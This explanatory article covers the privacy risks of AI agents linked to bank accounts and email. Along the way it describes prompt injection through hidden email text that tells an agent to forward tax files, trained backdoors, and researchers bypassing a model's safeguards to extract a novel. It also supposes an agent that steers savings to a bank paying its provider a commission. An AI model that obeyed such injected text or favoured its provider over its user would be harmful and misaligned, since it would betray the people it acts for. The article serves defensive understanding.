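# Trusting an AI model with private and financial data when the model or its provider may be compromised

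## What does a user have to trust when an AI agent handles private data?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act for a person. The model is a trained network, a very large set of numbers (its weights), that reads and produces text. On its own it can only answer, but the software around it, called the harness, gives it instructions, a memory, passwords or other permissions, and tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a link to a bank. In an example from *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026), a chatbot helps a person word a reply to a colleague's email, while an agent can receive the email, work out an answer and send it. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, dates the general move from chatbots to agents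 to around the start of 2026.

An AI agent often needs real records to do its work. To fill in a tax return, it needs the user's mortgage statement, wages, Social Security numbers and children's names, whereas a user can ask a chatbot how mortgage interest affects a tax bill and reveal almost nothing. Those records pass through machines that belong to several companies, and the user can inspect very little of what happens there. The user has to trust the companies to keep their promises, the model to follow its instructions, and both to withstand outsiders who want the data or the money.

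In a hypothetical household, two working adults in the United States have two children, a mortgage, a checking account and a savings account that pays almost no interest. They give an AI agent a folder of tax papers, a live feed of their bank transactions, and access to the email account where they receive childcare bills and charity receipts. They ask it to prepare this year's tax return and to move $10,000 of their savings into an account with a higher interest rate.

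### Which products already link AI to bank accounts

Several companies began to offer parts of this in 2026. OpenAI let US subscribers on its Pro plan link their financial accounts to ChatGPT from May 15, and added the Plus plan on June 25, according to its article *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026). Linking works through Plaid, a company that connects apps to banks, and covers more than 12,000 financial institutions. ChatGPT can read balances, transactions, investments and debts, but not full account numbers.

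Anthropic followed on November 5 with a test version for paying US subscribers, also through Plaid. The user signs in to the bank through Plaid, so Claude does not see the bank password. For each account the user chooses, Claude sees the bank's name; the account's name, type, last four digits, balance and credit limit; and up to two years of transactions (Anthropic, *Introducing Personal Finance in Claude*, 2026). Plaid (2026) describes a similar connection to checking, savings and loan accounts for Computer, a product of the AI company Perplexity. Google's Gemini can analyse spending through Google Wallet, according to Keverenge's *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* (2026).

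OpenAI and Anthropic both make the link read-only, so either product could tell the household that its savings earn too little, but neither could move the $10,000. To move the money, the household needs an agent that can operate a website, such as Meta's Muse, which launched in the United States in September 2026. Meta says Muse can open a browser and fill out forms. Some customers already give agents their bank usernames and passwords, against the banks' terms, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Citi forbids such logins.

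### The path of one request

One of the adults in the household types "prepare our return from these papers" on a laptop and attaches the folder. The harness then handles the request. It may run on the laptop or on a computer controlled by the provider (the company that offers the service). Muse runs on a provider-controlled virtual machine, a walled-off share of a larger computer. Ortutay reports that, according to Meta, this machine holds both the agent and the user's data.

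The harness builds a prompt, one long text containing the provider's standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may use, the household's request and the contents of the tax papers. It sends the prompt to the host, the company that runs the model. In some products the prompt goes first to a router, a service that picks one of several possible hosts and passes the prompt on. Software on the host's machines cuts the prompt into short pieces of text (tokens), turns each into a list of numbers, and feeds the numbers through the model, which produces its reply one token at a time.

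The model's first reply will probably be a request to use a tool, such as a search of the mailbox for childcare receipts. The model cannot search anything itself, so the harness logs in to the mail service with the household's permission, collects the matching messages and adds them to the prompt. It then sends the whole prompt back along the same path, and the model produces its next request. This repeats until the tax return is ready.

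A model keeps no record of a conversation between calls, so the software around it has to supply the earlier text each time. If the tax return takes 60 calls and the harness never trims the prompt, a wage statement in the first prompt passes through the router and the host 60 times. Some services avoid this by storing the conversation themselves, which reduces the number of transmissions but creates another stored copy.

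Data also leaks through the tools an agent uses. If the agent searches the web for the childcare credit available to a couple with two children and an income of $143,000, the search company learns the income. Buterin lists leaks through search queries and other online services separately from the data the model's operator receives.

| Place | What is readable there | Copies that may remain |
|---|---|---|
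| The household's device | Everything the household gives the agent | Original files, chat history, drafts of the return |
| Harness | The full prompt, plus passwords and access permissions | Memory files, conversation history, records of each action |
| Router | Every prompt and reply it relays | Request logs |
| Host | Every prompt and reply, while the model works on them | Logs for fault-finding or abuse checks, saved intermediate results, backups |
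| Mail service, bank link, websites | Whatever the agent requests or submits | Search records, form entries, sent mail |

Not every product has every link. A large AI company's own app usually doesn't use a router, and the model's provider and host may be the same company. A small firm's tax app that reaches another company's model through a router has every link, but its users see only the small firm's name.

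Copies of the same fact can also be kept for different lengths of time. When a user disconnects a bank account from ChatGPT, OpenAI promises to delete the synced account data within 30 days. Financial details mentioned in conversation stay in the chat history until the user deletes those chats. ChatGPT also keeps separate "financial memories", such as a savings goal or a debt to a relative, which the user has to delete on another page. A user who only disconnects the bank may therefore leave details of their income and debts in both places.

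### What encryption protects, and what it cannot

All this traffic is normally encrypted. The laptop and the provider's server agree on a secret key using TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. Anyone who intercepts the traffic, such as the owner of a café's wireless network, gets scrambled data and can learn little more than which service the laptop contacted and roughly how much it sent.

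TLS protects a connection between two machines, and the receiving machine holds the key because it has to read what arrives. A router that receives the household's prompt decrypts it, reads enough to decide where to send it, and encrypts it again for the next connection. The host then decrypts it again. A padlock in the browser therefore indicates that nobody intercepted the prompt on its way to the provider, but not what the provider, the router or the host does with it afterwards. Encryption of stored files has the same limit. A company that encrypts its own disks usually holds the keys, so the encryption protects the household if someone steals a disk, but not from the company itself.

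The text has to be readable somewhere because the model does arithmetic on numbers that stand for pieces of text, relying on patterns among those numbers that it learned in training. Good encryption destroys those patterns, so the model can't make sense of an encrypted wage statement. Mathematical methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Buterin judged in April 2026 that they require so much extra computation that anyone who could afford to use them for a given model could run the same model at home.

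End-to-end encryption, which the messaging service Signal uses, goes further than TLS. The sender's phone encrypts a message and only the recipient's phone can decrypt it, so the company carrying it never holds a readable copy. Meredith Whittaker, Signal's president, argues that agents undo this protection because they complete tasks by drawing on many sources of data. For a task that involves a person's friends, she reasons, an agent needs that person's Signal contacts and messages. "That access is an attack vector," she told Nolan (2025), in *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging*, adding that it defeats Signal's purpose.

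Whittaker's best-known example responds to Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who had predicted that Copilot would do a family's Christmas shopping after listening in on the family group chat. She said Copilot would need her credit card, browser, Signal messages, home address and calendar, and the ability to write to her siblings in her name. For Signal, she said, such a system would amount to "a kind of a backdoor", meaning a way around the encryption. The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’* sums up her position: agents need near-total access to a user's digital life and are therefore incompatible with end-to-end encryption.

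An agent with access to decrypted messages defeats end-to-end encryption almost by definition. The encryption still keeps out the phone network and Signal itself, so The Next Web goes too far in treating it as irrelevant to privacy. But the promise that only the people in the conversation can read it no longer holds for any of them. If one sibling connects an agent that uses a remote model, the others' messages also go to that model's host without anyone asking them.

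The access an agent gets is partly a design choice, so the claim that agents need near-total access is more doubtful. The bank links that OpenAI and Anthropic offer cover only the accounts a user picks. Nolan notes that Meta says the assistant in its messaging apps cannot read messages unless a user explicitly sends them to it. Buterin lets a model read his email and Signal messages, but he runs it on his own computer, and a human has to approve any message to another person.

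The household's case shows why users still tend to grant the broad access Whittaker warns about. Nobody knows in advance which of several thousand emails contain a deductible expense, so the quick solution is to give the agent the whole mailbox, which also holds medical results, a quarrel with a brother and the password resets for every other account. Whittaker's complaint is strongest when the agent is part of the phone's or computer's operating system, because an app like Signal then has little power to keep it out, whatever the app's users prefer.

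### Three separate questions

"Can I trust it with my data?" runs together several questions that have different answers. For the household there are three.

**The user has to trust that the data will stay confidential.** Suppose the host keeps prompts for a month to trace faults, and a thief gets into the log. The thief now has four Social Security numbers, even though the tax return was correct and the savings went to the right account. Confidentiality can also fail without bad faith, for example if the agent attaches the draft return to an email to the wrong person.

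**Will the model act for the user?** Suppose a household asks an agent to find a better savings account for its $10,000. The agent finds one that pays 4.2% and another that pays 3.4%. It picks the 3.4% account because the model's provider earns a commission from that bank and has trained or instructed the model to favour it. The household loses $80 a year without any data leaking, and it will probably never notice, because the new account is still better than its old one.

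A user has to trust that the agent will resist outsiders who try to hijack it. For example, a stranger could send a household an email that looks like a charity receipt but contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the tax folder to an outside address. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, the model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, against its user's wishes. Nolan describes an equivalent attack on AI web browsers, where a malicious page can lead the agent to hand over emails or open accounts. The attack works because the household's request and the stranger's email reach the model as parts of one text, and the model has no fully reliable way to distinguish its user's instructions from the contents of a document. The attacker needs only an email address, not the household's password or access to the provider.

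A good answer to one of the three questions leaves the other two open. A household that distrusts every provider can run a downloaded model on its own computer, which goes a long way towards keeping its data confidential. But the model will still read the false charity receipt, and whoever trained it may have given it a hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition. Buterin, who favours this arrangement, counts loss of privacy to remote models, attacks through outside content, accidental leaks and deliberately trained backdoors as four separate risks. Conversely, a trustworthy model that resists every hijack can run on the machines of a company that sells its logs.

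The same distinction applies to companies' promises. Anthropic states that it does not train its models on conversations in its personal finance section, which concerns confidentiality. It also states that the service carries no advertisements or sponsored recommendations and that it has no loans or credit cards of its own to offer, which concerns whose interests the model serves. Read-only access limits the damage a hijacked or disloyal model can do, because the model cannot move money out of the account, but two years of transactions still show which doctors, churches and lawyers a family pays. At OpenAI, the user's general settings determine whether conversations are used for training. OpenAI also plans, with the financial software company Intuit, to let users go from a credit card recommendation to an application inside ChatGPT. Once a recommendation can lead to a purchase, someone can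 profit from a small bias in how the cards are ranked. All of these are the companies' own commitments, and a household has no way to verify them.

### Why confidentiality is not enough

Cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier thinks the debate about AI assistants has focused too much on secrecy. Security specialists traditionally divide their subject into confidentiality (only the right people can read the data), integrity (the data are accurate, complete and free from tampering) and availability (the data are there when someone needs them). Schneier's *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* (2025) argues that the field is good at availability, is working on confidentiality, and has never properly solved integrity. Poor integrity is dangerous in AI assistants because they act on the information they hold about a person. Today that information is incomplete, outdated and partly false, and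 there is no standard way to correct it.

His distinction between read attacks and write attacks is useful for the household. In a read attack, someone copies the tax return. In a write attack, someone changes a record, such as the bank details in the agent's memory, and the tax refund goes to a stranger's account even though no secret has leaked. Prompt injection is also at least partly a write attack, because the attacker adds text to what the model reads, and that text displaces the household's own instructions.

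Schneier proposes keeping personal data in a store separate from any AI system. The store would have to meet six requirements: gather data from many sources, serve many different models, prove to outsiders that the data are accurate, give the user detailed control and a record of every access, resist both read and write attacks, and be easy to use without security training. The household could release this year's wage forms and transactions to the tax agent, see afterwards what the agent had opened, and withdraw permission once the return was filed. Schneier discloses that he has an interest in the idea because he works on a system of this type at the company Inrupt.

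Such a store would give the household a correct record that it controls, which it now lacks. It would do less to protect data after releasing it. Once an agent receives a wage form, the harness and the host can read and copy it as before, and withdrawing permission does not erase their copies. Schneier also expects that a model could not easily manipulate people who can see and correct the data it uses. That holds for manipulation that relies on false or hidden data, but the agent that chose the 3.4% account had accurate data, so there were no errors to correct.

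Schneier's *AI and Trust* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of trust. People trust a friend because of who the friend is, and they trust a bank or an airline because it behaves reliably. Schneier expects AI to make people confuse the two, and the companies that control it to profit from the confusion. An agent that writes warmly about the family's plans encourages them to trust it as they would a friend. The household needs to know whether the software and the companies involved will behave predictably, and the tone of the messages is no evidence of that.

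### How dependence adds up

The household depends on several parties at once, and the risks accumulate even when each party is quite reliable. Take five links: the provider, the router, the host, the model and the account-linking service. Suppose each has a probability of 0.99 of being sound over a year, in the sense that it neither leaks nor misuses nor corrupts anything, and suppose that they succeed or fail independently. The probability that all five are sound is then the product

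0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951.

If each of five links has an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails that year is nearly one in twenty. With ten links, the probability that none fails in a year is 0.904. With five links over ten years, the probability that none fails is about 0.605, if each year is independent of the last.

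The 0.99 is only an illustration, and real links differ widely. If four links are sound with probability 0.99 and the router with probability 0.80, the product is about 0.768. Making the other four perfect would raise it only to 0.80, so a household in that position gains far more from dropping the router than from any improvement elsewhere. The links that matter also change with the question. Confidentiality depends on everyone who handles the text. Whether the agent picks the right savings account depends mostly on the model and on the company that trained and instructed it, though a router that secretly substitutes a cheaper model would matter too.

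Independence is the weaker assumption, because links can fail together. The provider, the router and the account-linking service may all rent computers from the same cloud company, or one stolen administrator password may give access to two of them. If each of the five links has a 0.99 chance of being sound but we don't know how their failures are related, the chance that all five are sound can be anywhere from 0.95, if no two ever fail at the same time, to 0.99, if they only ever fail together.

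Shared failures thus make the whole chain look slightly safer, but they do harm when one link is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose the provider has a second model check every payment before it goes out, and each model misses one hijacking attempt in a hundred. If their misses are independent, one attempt in 10,000 gets past both. But if the second model is a copy of the first and falls for the same tricks, as many as one in a hundred can get through, in which case the check gives the household no added protection.

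## What may the provider do with the data it receives?

A provider can use a household's data in many ways without breaking any promise, because the household agreed to most of them when it accepted the terms of service. Depending on the product and the plan, the provider may train future models on conversations, let employees and contractors read some of them, keep copies after the user deletes them, and use them to choose advertisements. It may also have to give conversations to a court or the police. A setting that stops one of these uses usually doesn't stop the others.

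### Two comparisons of the providers' terms

Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, and her colleagues compared the terms of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), they read 28 documents, including privacy policies, linked sub-policies, and help pages that users can reach from the chat window. They based their method on California's consumer privacy law, which all six companies must obey. They asked whether each company trains on what users type, what other personal data it collects for training, and what choices users have.

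All six providers trained their models on consumer chats by default. Some kept the data indefinitely, and only some stated that they remove identifying details before training. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also routinely merged chat data with data from their other products, such as searches and purchases.

In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026), the law professor Theodore Christakis compared the policies, help pages and on-screen notices of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. He collected them between February 1 and 23, 2026, and looked only at consumer accounts. Where a company's documents were unclear, he recorded that as a finding.

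| Service | Training on consumer chats | What opting out involves | How long the company keeps chats that staff reviewed or software flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On by default | Chat history stays; rating a reply can undo the opt-out for that chat | No separate period disclosed |
| Gemini | On while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | The user loses saved chats; Google still stores new ones for up to 72 hours | Up to 3 years, even if the user deletes the chat |
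| Claude | On by default since September 2025 | Background storage falls from up to 5 years to 30 days | Flagged chats up to 2 years, their risk scores up to 7 |
| Grok | On by default | Access stays; rating a reply can undo the opt-out for that chat | No separate period disclosed |
| DeepSeek | Policy permits it; default unclear | Unclear | No separate period disclosed |

These entries describe what Christakis found on February 23, 2026. His summary, that every major provider trains on consumer chats by default, slightly overstates his evidence about DeepSeek. He also writes that the findings do not reveal "a landscape of abuse". But he and King both studied what companies publish, which can't reveal whether a company secretly does something else.

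### Training on conversations

To train on a conversation, a provider copies it into a large collection of text, usually after software has tried to filter out personal details. It then adjusts the model's weights so that the model predicts that text better. Providers do this in occasional training runs, so a wage statement that the household uploads today will not appear in a neighbour's chat tomorrow. After a run, the text has influenced a great many weights, and the provider has no reliable way to remove one family's contribution.

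For this reason an opt-out only affects later data. ChatGPT users on personal plans share data for training by default, and switching this off applies only to new conversations, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. OpenAI doesn't train by default on data from its business plans or from companies that build products on its models. But if the household uses a small firm's tax app that runs on an OpenAI model, it also has to read that firm's terms, since the firm may use the data for its own purposes.

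Users can also easily undo an opt-out by accident. Suppose one of the adults has switched training off, and ChatGPT then finds a childcare credit that the couple had missed. If she clicks the thumbs-up button, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* allows the company to train on the entire conversation, including the wages and the children's names. xAI, which makes Grok, had the same rule in February. Google's promise not to train on chats when activity is off also applied only if the user sent no feedback.

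Outside Europe, Google's users could refuse training only by giving up saved chats and the features that depend on them. This is a problem for a household that prepares its tax return over three weekends and needs to come back to the same conversation. Anthropic let users refuse training and keep their history, but it reserved the right to use conversations that its safety software flags to improve that software, enforce its rules and do safety research.

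By default, OpenAI can also train its models on conversations about linked bank accounts, so a household that has never opened ChatGPT's settings page has agreed to this.

When a user opts out of training, the provider still receives the conversation, saves it so that the user can return to it, and scans it for abuse.

### How a model can repeat its training text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training raises the probability of the tokens that came next in the training text. From most text, the model learns general patterns, such as the usual layout of a letter to a tax office. But if a passage appears many times, or is too unusual for general patterns to predict, the model may in effect store the passage itself.

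Given the opening words, the probability that a model will continue with one exact passage of *n* tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If each token in a 100-token passage has a probability of 0.5, the chance that the model outputs the whole passage is below 10⁻³⁰. If each has a probability of 0.99, the chance is about 37%. Someone trying to extract text can also repeat the request. A passage with a 1% chance of appearing in one attempt has a chance of 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, of appearing at least once in 200 attempts.

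Christakis describes an experiment in which A. Feder Cooper and colleagues gave commercial models the openings of well-known novels and asked them to continue. Gemini 2.5 reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of a novel after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. All three models are now old, but they were in public use, and their makers had built in protections against such copying.

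A tax return is much harder to extract than a famous novel, which probably appears in the training data many times, in whole or in quotation, and whose first sentence anyone can look up. The household's return might appear once, with some of the names removed, and a stranger would not know how it begins. Christakis found few publicly documented cases in which a mainstream chatbot repeated someone's private chat. Google found no personal information in the text that its Gemini 2 models had memorised, though its detection software may have missed some.

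The risk to any one household is therefore probably small, though agents could increase it. If an agent resends a wage statement with each call, and the provider trains on every call without removing duplicates, the statement will appear many times in the training data and the model is likely to memorise it.

Christakis also asked the five chatbots how likely they were to leak unpublished ideas from a chat. All five called the risk very low or negligible, then recommended a long list of precautions. He finds this revealing, but it is weak evidence about the risk, because chatbots recommend precautions on almost any subject and, as he notes, are unreliable about their own companies' data practices.

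### Who can read the conversations

Employees or contractors at all five companies may read some conversations. Software commonly scans chats for signs of abuse and passes suspicious ones to a person. Companies also sample chats so that people can rate the replies, and support staff may open a chat when a customer reports a fault.

According to OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*, authorised staff may look at content to provide support, handle legal matters or improve its models, and opting out of training prevents only the last of these uses. The company logs every access and trains those staff. Users can't see the log, and Christakis found that they typically can't find out whether anyone has selected their conversation for review. He recommends that companies notify users when this happens or show them a record of it.

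Google and Anthropic separate a chat from the user's account before a reviewer sees it. This does little to hide the identity of a family that uploads its tax papers, because the text includes their names and address. Google tells Gemini users not to enter anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, and Christakis singles out this warning for its candour. OpenAI's FAQ now contains a similar request, even though OpenAI also invites the same users to link their bank accounts.

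In 2025 Business Insider interviewed four contract workers who rated conversations with Meta's chatbots through two staffing platforms, Alignerr and Outlier. Smith (2025) reports in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* that users gave their real names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some wrote as if to a friend or a romantic partner, and sent selfies and explicit photos. The workers said that unredacted personal data was more common in Meta's projects than in similar work for other Silicon Valley companies.

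Meta replied that it has strict policies on access to personal data, limits what contractors see, and instructs them how to handle any personal information they come across. It added that contractors on projects to personalise its AI may see certain personal information, as its published terms allow. Four workers' accounts are too few to show how often this happens or whether Meta is worse than its competitors. But Meta did not deny that contractors saw personal information, and its reply confirms that this access was part of the job. Smith recalls that Apple, Amazon and Microsoft had used contractors in a similar way to review recordings from their voice products.

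Christakis's main proposal is a "Sealed Mode" for conversations about the most sensitive subjects. The provider would not train on these conversations or use them for advertising, would delete them quickly, and would let staff see them only in narrowly defined cases that an auditor could check. His example is health, but the mode would suit the household's tax folder just as well. He wants technical barriers to enforce as much of this as possible, because a company can later change what it promised.

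### What remains after the user presses delete

OpenAI promises to remove a deleted ChatGPT conversation from its systems within 30 days. Its *US privacy policy*, updated on September 10, 2026, lists the exceptions. OpenAI may keep data longer to fight fraud and abuse, to maintain security, to keep financial records, or to comply with the law. It may also keep content from accounts it has banned. The promise doesn't cover conversations that a user allowed OpenAI to train on and that OpenAI has already separated from the account.

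OpenAI now offers a Tax Checkup, which estimates a household's tax bill but does not file the return. According to OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*, it stores documents uploaded during a checkup with an extra layer of encryption and tries to remove Social Security numbers before the model receives the contents. The model may still receive a Social Security number if the user uploaded the same wage form in an earlier chat or if ChatGPT finds the form in the user's Gmail. Deleting the tax document does not delete the estimate, and the user has to delete the conversation separately.

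Temporary chats avoid some of this. They stay out of the user's history and create no memories, and OpenAI deletes them within 30 days, with the same exceptions for safety and law. But they would be of limited use to the household because ChatGPT cannot open linked bank accounts in them. Zero data retention, under which a company promises to store nothing after it has answered, is stricter but available only to selected business customers.

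The company that holds the data can also change. OpenAI's policy allows it to transfer personal data to a successor in a sale or bankruptcy, and to share data with the other party during negotiations.

### Advertising

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, on its Free and Go plans. The more expensive Plus and Pro plans have none. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a system separate from the chat model selects each ad based on the subject of the current conversation, the text of the ad and the audience the advertiser requested. If several ads qualify, the system also uses the advertisers' bids. With personalisation on, it can also use past chats and saved memories.

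A user who turns personalisation off still gets ads that match the current conversation. To avoid ads, the user has to pay for Plus or Pro, or accept a free version with fewer messages and tools. Personalisation was on by default when Christakis checked in February. More recently, OpenAI has asked some users first whether they want it, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*.

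Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of clicks, and never the conversations. They can still learn something about a person who clicks. If a bank aims an ad at conversations about moving savings, it can infer that a visitor who arrives through the ad was discussing that.

These rules matter more to the household now that OpenAI has extended linked bank accounts to the Free and Go plans, which show ads. Under OpenAI's *Ad policies*, updated on November 20, 2026, approved US companies may advertise deposit accounts, credit cards, mortgages and personal loans. If the household asks where to put its $10,000, an ad for a savings account may appear under the answer. OpenAI does not place ads in conversations that reveal serious financial hardship or a risk of losing one's home, so its software has to examine conversations for signs of hardship.

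OpenAI's published list of signals for choosing ads includes the current conversation and the model's personalised replies, but not linked bank data. However, once ChatGPT has written "you have $10,000 in an account that pays almost nothing", the balance is part of the conversation and so could be used to choose ads.

OpenAI's policy also allows it to receive information from advertisers about a user's purchases, which it uses to measure how well ads work. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* dates this language to the April 30, 2026 version and reports that OpenAI had an internal target of $2.4 billion in advertising revenue for the year.

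Meta uses conversations with its AI to personalise content and ads across its services, though it excludes some sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics, according to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI*. Anthropic promised in February to keep Claude free of ads, and said it would explain its reasons if it needed to revisit this. In January the head of Google DeepMind said there were no plans for ads in Gemini, but by August Axios was listing Google among the companies exploring advertising on their chatbots.

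### Courts and police

A court can order a provider to hand over conversations, and the provider generally has to obey a valid order. This could happen to the household in a divorce, if one spouse's lawyer asks for chats in which the other discussed moving savings. Privacy settings do not block such a demand. If the chats were deleted early enough, there may be nothing left to hand over, but a court can punish someone who deletes relevant evidence once a lawsuit is under way.

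So far, lawyers and police have often taken chatbot transcripts from the user's own phone or computer. The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* reports a dozen court cases over two years in which public records cited such transcripts. In many cases, the transcripts came from a search of the user's device. A Missouri man, for example, let an officer search his phone without a warrant. The newspaper counted only cases that appeared in public records, so the true number is certainly higher.

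Providers may also go to the police on their own initiative. OpenAI says it does this when a conversation shows an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Its privacy policy is broader, allowing it to share data with authorities, "industry peers" or other third parties, in compliance with the law, if it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has violated its terms. Companies face pressure to report more. OpenAI had banned the account of the suspect in the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, but had not told the Canadian authorities about the suspect's conversations. The Washington Post reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for this.

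The broadest order so far covered users who were not suspected of any wrongdoing. The New York Times had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of how ChatGPT reproduced its articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, so for several months OpenAI had to keep consumers' temporary chats and the conversations they had deleted. The order did not affect Enterprise and Edu customers, or business customers with zero data retention.

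OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on September 26, 2025, but the logs already saved under the order remained available for the case. In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld a separate order requiring OpenAI to give the newspaper's side a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. A court can therefore override a provider's promise to delete data, even if the users concerned have no part in the case.

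### Is this different from trusting a bank or an accountant?

The household has trusted other companies with this information for years. Its bank sees every payment, its accountant sees its income, and its email service stores the receipts. All of them must answer valid subpoenas and employ people who can open the files. The US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that bank customers have no constitutional right to privacy in their bank's records. Using personal data for advertising is not new either, since Google scanned the text of Gmail messages to personalise ads until 2017.

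The comparison is fair for storage and court orders, but duties of secrecy differ more. A US tax preparer who knowingly or recklessly uses a client's return information for another purpose without permission commits a crime. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires banks to protect customer data and to let customers refuse some kinds of sharing with outside companies. OpenAI states that ChatGPT is not a fiduciary, an investment adviser or a tax preparer. A court may disagree about the last of these, because the Treasury's rules on tax preparers also cover some makers of tax software. Still, a household can't count on a chatbot company having the same duty of secrecy as an accountant.

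Government examiners also visit banks regularly and can demand to see their internal systems. An AI company must obey state privacy laws, and the Federal Trade Commission can sue it for breaking its published promises, but no examiner routinely checks how it handles consumer chats. Email services are supervised more like AI companies than like banks, but a 1986 federal law generally forbids them to give message contents to private litigants. It is less clear that this law protects chatbot conversations.

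An AI provider may receive more kinds of personal data than a bank does. A bank sees a payment to a lawyer, but the chat may also contain the question that led to the payment, the state of the user's marriage, and what the children know about it. Christakis similarly argues that a conversation links a topic to a person's fears, family and money, whereas a search query reveals just the topic. Memory features add to this over time. Christakis writes in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* that they simultaneously create new material for training, human review, advertising and court orders. An agent with access to the user's mailbox and bank account can hold in one place what the bank, the accountant and the doctor hold separately.

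The commercial incentives of banks and AI companies are harder to compare. Banks also use what they know about customers to sell loans and credit cards, but they have an established way to make money from each customer, and many AI companies are still looking for one. OpenAI lost close to $8 billion in 2025, when only about 5% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users paid. Its CEO, Sam Altman, called advertising "a last resort" for the business in May 2024, and OpenAI began testing ads in February 2026.

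A large provider has strong reasons to keep its word. It would earn very little from secretly selling one family's tax return. To earn much, it would have to sell millions of them, and many employees would know. A single leak could then drive away customers, including the businesses that pay the most. Anthropic spent $8 million on a Super Bowl campaign that promised no ads in Claude, so it would lose a lot by introducing them quietly. Secret, deliberate misuse by a large provider is therefore probably one of the smaller risks the household faces.

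Concern for its reputation does less to deter a company from changes it makes openly. Anthropic announced that it would start training on consumer chats, asked users to choose whether to allow it, and kept growing. OpenAI also announced its ads. A company can even survive a public scandal. After the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica harvested the data of tens of millions of Facebook users, Facebook paid a $5 billion fine and remained one of the largest companies in the world. The small firm behind an unfamiliar tax app has less to lose than these companies, and could close before its customers learned what it had done with their data.

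## How often do prompts leak from the companies that handle them?

A provider can keep every promise in its terms and still lose a household's data to a thief, or pass it to another company that has made the household no promises. Nobody has measured how often this happens. The best evidence comes from an experiment by the security company Dragos, which its chief research officer, HD Moore, described in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (November 19, 2026). Between July and November 2026, Moore's team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained fake secrets that existed nowhere else, and the team waited to see whether anyone used them. The team found thieves inside three companies that host models, none of which knew until Dragos told them.

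### How a planted secret identifies a leak

A canary token is a fake secret that alerts its owner when anyone uses it. Dragos planted canary tokens in the form of web links, passwords, and keys to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The AWS keys worked, but they opened empty accounts that recorded every attempt to use the keys.

Suppose the team wants to test a host that it reaches through a router. It creates a new AWS key, puts it in one prompt, and notes the time, model, router, host and privacy setting. It sends the prompt once and never uses the key again. If someone tries to log in with the key nine days later, AWS records the attempt and the team looks up the key in its notes. Only that prompt contained the key, so whoever used it must have got it, directly or indirectly, from a machine that handled the prompt.

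An ordinary password could not prove this, because its owner has typed it into several devices and a thief could have taken it from any of them. The codes are also too long for guessing to be a realistic explanation. There are 36²⁰ (about 10³¹) possible codes of 20 letters and digits, so even with two million of them planted, a random guess has less than one chance in 10²⁴ of matching one.

A single alarm identifies the route, but not which company on it leaked, because the router and the host both read the prompt. If keys sent straight to the host also set off alarms, and keys sent through the same router to other hosts do not, the host is the likely source. If keys sent through the router leak whichever host receives them, the router is the more likely source.

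Prompts may also pass through undisclosed companies. To find them, Moore's team built "something like traceroute for AI inference", according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. (Traceroute, a standard tool, lists the machines a message crosses on the internet.) Each request contained the address of an image on Dragos's server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its internet address. The team also sent slightly faulty requests to trigger error messages. Each router wraps the next system's error message inside its own, so the message that came back showed the chain of systems.

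An alarm from a key is stronger evidence of theft than one from a link. Security software often opens links automatically to check whether they are dangerous, but no legitimate system logs in to a stranger's cloud account.

### Thefts at three hosts

The earliest of the three thefts began in mid-July. The largest, in late October, involved a couple of hundred AWS keys, each of which Dragos had sent in exactly one request to one host. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that during a few short windows the thief took every request the team sent. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the host had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the thief was copying requests as they entered the host's system. This is unconfirmed, but it fits the evidence well, since a thief who copied only the model's input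 would never have seen the rejected requests.

The thief tested some keys within hours, then listed stored files, searched for more passwords, and tried to create new users to keep access if the owner cancelled the key. This produced tens of thousands of requests to AWS. The thief also tried to switch on Amazon's service for running AI models, which would have let them use expensive models at the victim's cost. One attacker seems to have had access to two of the hosts at once, because secrets sent to both turned up together almost immediately on a single rented server. On November 1 the same attacker began using ARTEX, an AI-driven program for testing computer defences, but only to confirm that the keys still worked.

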